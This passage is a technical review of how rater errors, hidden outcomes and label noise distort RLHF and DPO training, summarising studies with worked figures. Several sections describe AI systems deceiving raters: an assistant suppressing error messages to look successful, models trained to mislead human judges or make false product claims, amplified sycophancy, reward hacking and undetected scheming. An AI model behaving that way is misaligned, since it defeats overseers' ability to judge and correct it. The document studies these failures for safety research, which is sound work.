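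Developers can also measure a bias on tasks where they know the goal. Suppose raters are told to choose the correct one of two answers to a factual question. They choose correctly 90% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. If the preference for length adds a constant to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, that constant is 0.9. Now suppose that on a request for advice, 62% of raters choose the longer answer, which corresponds to a gap of 0.49. Subtracting 0.9 gives −0.41, so the correction reverses the majority, and only about 40% would choose the longer answer without the bias. The correction is right only if length has the same effect in both tasks and is a bias in both. If people asking for advice value the extra detail, the correction removes a real preference.

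In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn how a person plans, including their biases, instead of relying on a fixed model. This sometimes recovered the person's rewards better than a wrong assumption did. However, the learned planner had to be differentiable to be trained, and the loss from replacing an exact planner with this approximate one was much larger than the gain from learning the biases. They recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

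A bias that the analyst understands can even be useful. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who can move towards one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward the person values more.

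### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unbiased raters can also mislead a developer when they do not see everything the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log without errors does not prove that the installation worked. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares logs by the expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the labels as judgements of what actually happened, so it learns how good each outcome looks to the rater.

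"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best one, it has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's results more than those of the best policy, which makes the policy look better. An example is an assistant that hides its errors. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy's results less than those of the best policy, but the policy gives up true reward to achieve this. An example is an assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

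The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Its proof compares the truly best policy with the best-looking one. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward, so its apparent reward minus its true reward is larger than the truly best policy's. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the best-looking policy must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

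A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can take them into account when interpreting the labels. Lang and colleagues show exactly what remains unknown even with unlimited labels. Adding a constant to every total reward doesn't affect the labels, as in ordinary RLHF. Apart from such a constant, two sets of total rewards are indistinguishable if they give every log the same expected value under the rater's beliefs. If no two different sets do this, the labels determine the total rewards up to a constant.

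In one of their installation tasks, the labels do not determine the rewards even when the developer models the rater's beliefs correctly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant suppressed them, and the labels imply that the log is worth 5. The labels are then consistent with a reward of 5 for both outcomes, but also with a reward of 0 for success without suppression and 50 for success with it. A system that learned the second set of rewards would always suppress error messages.

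In another task, a silent log may mean that the assistant installed a package successfully or skipped it. Here the labels do determine the total rewards if we assume that each total is a sum of rewards for individual states, because any change to the totals that would leave the labels the same cannot be written as such a sum. Without this assumption, the labels would be ambiguous even though the developer knows the rater's beliefs.

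Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew, using two settings of each task. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of the four cases, while training that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the labels in that case also fit worse rewards.

They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, provided the labels would determine the rewards if the beliefs were exactly right. The error can still be large if two very different sets of rewards produce almost the same labels.

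### When a model of the rater's view is good enough

People do not hold beliefs about every detail of what a system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe behaviour by a smaller set of features that matter to the rater. Each behaviour has true feature values, but the rater forms beliefs about them from an observation, and these beliefs may be wrong. The rater's judgement is a weighted sum of the believed values. If a video makes a robot hand appear to grasp a ball, the developer should attribute the rater's approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

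For example, suppose the features are "task completed" and "errors hidden". If raters never suspect hidden errors, they believe every combination is (0, 0) or (1, 0), so their labels contain no information about how much they dislike hidden errors. If an audit reveals hidden errors in some comparisons, the raters also judge (1, 1), and the labels determine both weights. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, feedback determines the value of every behaviour if each true combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that some observation leads the rater to believe. Knowing in advance that certain weights are impossible can also remove the ambiguity.

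This gives developers a practical reason to show raters some cases in full. It is enough for each important feature to be visible in some cases, if the developer knows what the rater believes in the others.

Knowing the rater's features exactly is unrealistic, and Lang and Forré weaken this requirement. A model of the rater is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. These conditions conflict, because adding features makes the model more likely to include what the rater has in mind but also adds weights that the feedback has to determine. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

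### Raters' beliefs about the system's abilities

A rater who sees everything may still have false beliefs about what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a skilled driver and dangerous for a poor one. In the paper's model, raters judge an action by how well they expect the system to perform afterwards.

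Labels then mix values with expectations. Suppose the short road saves time worth 1 unit, and the labels imply that raters consider it 1 unit worse overall. The raters must then expect an average loss of 2 units from crashes. This could mean a 20% chance of losing 10 units or a 2% chance of losing 100. If the car's actual chance of crashing is 5%, the short road is better by 0.5 units in the first case and worse by 4 in the second. The developer cannot work out which road the car should take from the labels alone, but could if they also knew what chance of a crash the raters had in mind.

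Dandekar and colleagues used videos of a simulated car to test whether raters' beliefs about a system affect their labels. One group first saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips, one showing faster, riskier driving and the other slower, more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis included only 46 people per group, out of 259 participants, and only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study is evidence that beliefs can influence labels, but it does not show how much they matter in ordinary rating work.

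They also prove that errors in these beliefs cause only a limited loss in a simple setting, where labels on single actions contain no random error and the trained policy follows all of them. If raters misjudge the long-term value of an action by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 10.

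In the simulations, labels were usually, but not always, most useful when the rater had accurate beliefs about the agent. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who expected no random moves. When 10% of moves were random, the rater who expected none produced the better result, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the rater who knew the true rate.

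### Correlated errors in judging alignment research

The same problems arise when people judge a body of research instead of individual responses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. The research has to produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest and each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

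The studies may all be wrong for the same reason, because they share methods and assumptions, the agents share training data and weights, and the human reviewers share biases. Suppose that ten studies each look for signs of scheming. A safe system always passes, and a scheming system has a 30% chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, ten passes are about 170,000 times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming system passes every study if it is false. Ten passes are then only about 10 times as likely from a safe system. If scheming and safety seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of scheming is still about 9%, and a thousand more studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

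Majority votes among raters fail for the same reason, as do estimates of rater error that treat agreement as accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for research done by AI agents than for research done by humans. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, and may produce more work than reviewers can check carefully.

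Science has progressed even though human researchers share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science corrects itself when later experiments or practical failures expose a mistake, while a mistake about the safety of a very capable system might become apparent only after it causes serious harm. This reply is strongest for dangers that researchers cannot safely reproduce in weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues offer little direct evidence that undetected errors are already common. Evaluators caught the errors they cite from current models, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks.

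Developers might reduce their dependence on flawed judgement by training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they cannot, or by dividing a hard judgement into easier parts. But to verify that the skill carries over, someone has to assess the hard task or predict how training generalizes. If the judgement is divided, the parts still have to be recombined, and a person who checks each part correctly can still reach the wrong overall probability by treating errors in the parts as independent.

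## What happens when a model is trained against rater errors

An average error rate describes the answers that raters have judged so far. Training and selection move a system towards the highest-rated answers, among which overrated ones are more common. Suppose raters reliably give top marks to one kind of wrong answer, which a model produces once in 1,000 samples, and judge everything else correctly. They then judge 99.9% of the model's answers correctly. If a developer draws 1,000 independent samples and keeps the best-rated one, the chance that at least one sample is of the overrated kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% with 100 samples and over 99% with 5,000.

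Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because, as in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With a penalty strength of β = 1, if the overrated answers earn 5 units more reward than all others, their share rises from 0.1% to 13%, and with 7 units more it rises to 52%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for any behaviour and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, is higher for answers that show the behaviour than for answers that do not. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

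For example, suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and receive a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these get 0 while 10% get 4, so their mean reward is only 0.4. Light training (β = 4) reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%, but heavier training (β = 1) increases it to 70%. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, moderate training has little sycophancy to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

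Suppose every rating independently has a 0.1% chance of being far too high, whatever the answer. The best-rated of 1,000 samples will be overrated about 63% of the time, but a second rating of the same answer would nearly always expose the mistake. The errors raise the average rating of every kind of answer equally, so over many rounds of training they do not push the model towards any one kind.

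### How random flips become fixed errors

Developers usually flip the labels once, fit a reward model to them, and use that reward model from then on, rather than making new random flips for each answer during training. If the flips happen to favour some kind of answer, the reward model overrates that kind of answer every time.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of answer, all equally good, and raters compare each kind with the same reference answer 100 times. The true share of votes for each is 50%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the estimated share for each kind, after correcting for the flips, has a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 3.2 standard errors above the true share, or about 77%. Without flips it would be about 66%, because ordinary disagreement between raters also leaves random error. With 10,000 comparisons for each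 kind, the highest estimate falls to about 53% even with the flips.

Collecting more labels removes the errors due to designed noise, but it also makes training more likely to pick up a bias that raters share. Suppose raters overrate one of the 1,000 kinds by 10 points, so that its share is 60%. With 100 comparisons for each kind, random errors usually push some other kind above it, but with 10,000 it almost always has the highest share.

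In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random, then used each one to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the choices. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were reversed, and at 50% the chosen answers scored no better than random samples. Every reward model's own scores for its choices kept rising as the number of samples grew, but this is not evidence of quality, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32.

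The reward model trained on coin flips favored longer answers. Its scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. Labels reversed half of the time contain no information about length, so this preference must come from the network, the training procedure or chance patterns in the flips. More labels would reduce such errors but would not improve selection at a 50% flip rate. The test is limited because the scoring model learned from the same dataset, so it measures agreement with the original labels, including any mistakes the original raters made.

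### Do raters make more mistakes after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human raters' error rates before and after the model was trained. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. For the question task, they did separate training runs with two reward models, a general one based on votes from a public chatbot arena and one based on human judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

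Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' judgements a lot:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
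|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems they could solve doesn't explain the increase. Less effort by the raters doesn't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

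*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the training code may account for much of this result. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

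Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly. It does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the rerun of the original code, and the newer model or the reasoning may account for the difference. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings.

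In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. The comparison is imperfect because the raters in their study could consult the passage for three minutes. Their measurements still show that raters can make many more mistakes after a model is trained against a reward model that lacks the information to check its answers, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is when both models have the information they need.

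Two later papers studied an assistant that advises shoppers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval given straight after the conversation, and another on approval given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A larger language model played the shopper during training. They then recruited 200 people. Each person talked to one of the two versions, decided whether to buy, rated the service, and rated it again after learning whether the product met their needs. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

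| Basis of training | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Approval after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People at first rated both versions about equally, even though one led to much worse purchases. For the version trained on immediate approval, first ratings had no significant correlation with utility. The study with people did not include the untrained model, so it does not show how much training increased people's errors. In simulations, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate approval steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell.

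In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared what such models claimed about products before and after training. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the assistant's product data listed a desired feature as present, listed it as absent, or did not mention it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Product data | Before training | After training |
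|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the data supported 73% of such claims before training and 39% afterwards. Separate tests suggested that the model could still detect whether the feature was present, and that the change was mainly in its statements. A language model classified the claims, so the figures measure false statements, not raters' mistakes. The two papers are not independent evidence, because the models came from the earlier project.

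Giving raters more time to check answers may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer grew after the research even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to check, which did not help overall. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

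The raters' errors in the study by Recchia and colleagues were partly shared, so training a model on their majority vote would often have rewarded the wrong answer. The researchers did not train a model on these judgements.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Developers try to limit the damage from reward errors partly by penalizing the trained model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and shows that the protection from this penalty depends on how often the starting model produces answers with extreme errors.

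A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as 1/t³ does. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, and so are errors whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t).

To see why this matters, suppose a policy produces answers with a reward above t in a share 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises the average reward by at least about 10, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which these answers have become more common:

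| Reward threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL divergence if the chance was 1/t³ | KL divergence if the chance was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears while the gain in reward remains. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so the average true value hardly changes if true values are light-tailed. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the average reward as high as one likes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but do not prove that training will find them.

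If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably makes the average true value grow without limit. For example, if error and true value are both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every increase in reward is, on average, a real improvement, so training for higher reward still selects better answers even though the reward model is often wrong.

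The errors must be independent of true quality here, not just average zero at every level of it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values have a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have none. If a developer accepts only answers above a very high reward threshold, nearly all of them come from the middle group and have large errors. Kwa and colleagues put the average true value of the accepted answers at zero in the limit. It should be 1, because the better answers in that group pass the threshold more easily, but the improvement still stops there.

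Rater errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Hiding a mistake, for example, raises an answer's rating and also makes the answer worse. In the example at the start of this section, the overrated answers earned at most 7 extra units, so the error was light-tailed, yet training raised the share of wrong answers from 0.1% to 52%.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. In earlier experiments, true quality eventually fell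 when a model was trained hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality were not independent. If so, light tails alone offer little protection.

### Debate when human errors are in unknown places

Another approach is to accept only conclusions that would hold despite rater errors. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their judges. Two systems argue for opposite conclusions, and people judge small parts of the argument. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has described what a developer would need to prove to rely on debate. It expects judges' random errors to cancel out during training, but considers systematic errors a serious problem.

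In May 2025, Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule that would tolerate some systematic errors. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. This is the corrupted fraction α applied to questions instead of labels. The debate then works as follows:

1. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. They divide the dispute into smaller questions that a person can answer.
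2. Bob chooses a rule that marks questions for rejection. It may mark at most a fraction α of the questions in an agreed distribution.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other answer.
4. The outcome of the debate depends on the answers after these changes.

If both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that would still hold if people answered any fraction α of the questions wrongly. If the statement is false and Alice's argument works only because people answer certain questions wrongly, Bob can mark all of those questions and supply the correct answers, because by assumption they make up at most a fraction α.

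The rule also makes it harder to establish true statements, because Bob can replace correct answers with false ones. Suppose α is 1% and Alice has several arguments, each sufficient on its own and each relying on a separate 0.5% of the question distribution. Bob can spoil two of these arguments, so Alice needs at least three to win. Irving is less sure what happens when the systems have limited computing power, because Bob can then mark only sets of questions that are simple enough to describe.

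#### Which questions count?

The fraction α means little without a specified distribution of questions, and Irving considers two. The natural distribution consists of questions people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions trained debaters put to people, and it may be very different because debaters can steer towards unusual questions.

Suppose people are wrong about one obscure topic that makes up 0.5% of natural questions, and right about everything else. If 80% of the questions in a debate concern that topic, people answer 80% of the debate's questions wrong, although their error rate on natural questions is 0.5%. If Bob can mark up to 1% of natural questions, he can mark the whole topic and correct these answers. But he could do the same to any other topic of that size on which people are right, so a true statement that depends on one narrow topic would fail.

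Measuring α on the induced distribution would prevent Bob from rejecting most of a debate. Developers can also observe this distribution by running the trained debaters, while they may not know the natural one. However, they would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about the questions the debaters choose, a much stronger assumption when one debater gains from human mistakes. The induced distribution also changes as the debaters train, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

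A rule that covers every possible question is also too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the statement but before the debate starts. For each question, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that earlier questions cannot influence later decisions. The developer can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many. But Cliff would need to work out a good strategy for the whole debate in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

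#### Wei Dai's objection and Irving's reply

In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose α. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers would provide some information about α if the distribution of questions is known. Otherwise, Irving suggested, developers could raise α until the debates stop making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need it for many safety settings.

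Neither suggestion fully answers the objection. A comparison with expert teams misses any mistakes that the experts share with ordinary judges. Raising α until progress stops shows how much error the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error there is. UK AISI suggests testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where correct answers are available, but acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other fields and that it is unclear what error rate is low enough.

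Dai also doubted that many important statements have arguments robust enough to win. As an analogy, he replaced the human judge with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice wants to show that a particular program stops but cannot prove it without the oracle. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject every one of them, and Alice loses even though the oracle is always right.

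Irving's reply did not address this analogy. Dai noted that the analogy assumes Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the statement under debate, as it does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose beforehand, it could not aim its rejections at one statement, but it would have to anticipate every human error that might matter in any debate.

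## Experiments with noise added on purpose

Researchers often test a training method by adding errors to a preference dataset. They flip a set share of the labels, typically 20% or 40%, and train the same starting model with several losses. They then compare the results using rewards, judges or test labels that the flips did not affect. Runs with the same loss differ only in the flips, so if quality falls as the flip rate rises, the flips caused the fall, apart from chance variation between runs. Comparing two datasets from different raters could not establish this, because the questions and responses would differ too.

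### Early tests of robust DPO

In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, which uses the de-biased loss, on film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive text. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped.

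| Training | Mean reward, DPO | Mean reward, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| De-biased loss, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The de-biased loss recovered all of the lost reward in DPO and about three quarters of it in RLHF. Label smoothing helped in RLHF but made DPO worse. These conditions were close to ideal for the correction, because every label was right before the flips and positive sentiment alone decided every comparison. By the earlier formula, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are worth about 400 clean ones, which may be plenty for such a simple task.

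Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. Robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against the rater-chosen responses by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. This suggests that the correction can help with ordinary rater error, but it does not show that 10% of the labels were wrong.

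### Unbiased DPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss for DPO and a matching one for reward models. For a label whose preferred response is ahead by a predicted gap h, the loss is

−log[(e^h + a) / (e^h + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

They derive it by working out how flips distort the best-fitting model and then reversing the distortion. Apart from a constant, this is the earlier likelihood with flips built in, because with P = e^h/(e^h + 1),

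η + (1 − 2η)·P = (1 − η)·(e^h + a) / (e^h + 1)

Unbiased DPO therefore applies the method that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 for random answers to DPO. The paper adds an analysis showing that setting a, the assumed flip rate, too high still leads to the correct ranking if one response is certainly better and both a and the true flip rate are below one half.

That assumption of certainty matters. Suppose 70% of raters really prefer A and no labels flip, so the recorded share is also 70%. A developer who sets a = 0.8 assumes a flip rate of 44%, under which the recorded share could never exceed 56%. The fitted gap then grows without limit, as it would if every rater preferred A, so overestimating the flip rate keeps the ranking but loses the size of the preference.

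Wang and colleagues tuned *a* instead of setting it from the known flip rate. They tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, and they suggest 0.8 as a default for a rescaled version of the loss. As *a* approaches 1, the loss divided by 1 − *a* approaches the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric and doesn't depend on the flip rate. The experiments are therefore closer to testing a symmetric loss than a correction that uses the true rate.

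The experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's outputs with those of its starting model. The table gives win rates averaged over the four combinations of model and dataset. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss and does not take a flip rate as input.

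| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Unbiased DPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Unbiased DPO beat ordinary DPO by 17.1 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, but it was already 9.6 points ahead when none were. Wang and colleagues point out that the original labels also contain errors, and resistance to those errors may explain part of the 9.6-point lead. But the new loss also changes the size of every update, which could improve training even on perfect labels.

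The reward model results separate these effects better. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared its choice with the starting model's default response. Averaged in the same way, the unbiased loss led the ordinary one by 2.3 points without added flips and by 8.5 points with 40% flips, so most of its advantage appeared only with the flips. For Qwen on HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the ordinary reward model's choices won only 43.9% of the time, so a developer would have done better to keep the default response. When Wang and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning in the same setting, the trained model beat the starting model 48.5% of the time with the ordinary loss and 56.5% with the unbiased one.

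#### The human evaluation

Three people judged outputs from Qwen models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of the preference labels flipped, using the first 100 test prompts. DPO won 62.6% of their comparisons with the starting model, and basic unbiased DPO won 67.6%. With GPT-5 as the judge on the same prompts, the win rates were 62% and 71%. The human judgements also favour unbiased DPO, but with 100 prompts each win rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points, about as large as the difference between the two methods. The evidence for a large advantage therefore comes from GPT-5's judgements.

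#### Flips that depend on the item

Wang and colleagues also varied the flip rate between pairs. They scored the responses in HH-RLHF with an ordinary reward model and flipped labels more often when two scores were close. For the Qwen model, the win rates at an average of 40% flips were:

| Loss | Same rate for every pair | Higher rate for close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.2% | 56.4% |
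| Robust DPO | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Unbiased DPO | 73.0% | 68.0% |

Unbiased DPO's lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 14.8 points to 11.6, and at an average of 20% flips it shrank from 13.0 to 9.2. Part of the benefit therefore depended on flips being equally common across items. The item-dependent noise in this test was also fairly mild, because a wrong label does little harm when two responses are nearly equal. The test does not cover raters who are often wrong about answers that are clearly bad but look good.

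### Flips with a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random label flips with flips that depend on response length and make the labels favour shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured how often its ranking of test pairs matched the labels. Their method, GAPO, shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch of pairs, then reduces the influence of the pairs whose margins fall most. It does not model label noise.

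| Noise | Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| Random | Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Random | GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| By length | Ordinary DPO | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| By length | Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| By length | GAPO | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

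For ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Random flips weaken every pattern in the labels by the same proportion, whereas flips by length add a new pattern that the model can learn. Dr. DPO did better than ordinary DPO at every random flip rate, but worse once 20% of the labels were flipped by length. This is probably because, after the model has learned to prefer short responses, correct labels that favour long ones have a high loss, so Dr. DPO treats them as outliers.

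GAPO did best or tied for best throughout, but it also lost nearly 15 points when 40% of labels were flipped by length. Its weights separated good labels from bad ones only weakly, even when the flips were random. In a run with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. The accuracy of ordinary DPO rose when flips by length increased from 10% to 20%, which suggests differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

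#### Shifted and random ratings

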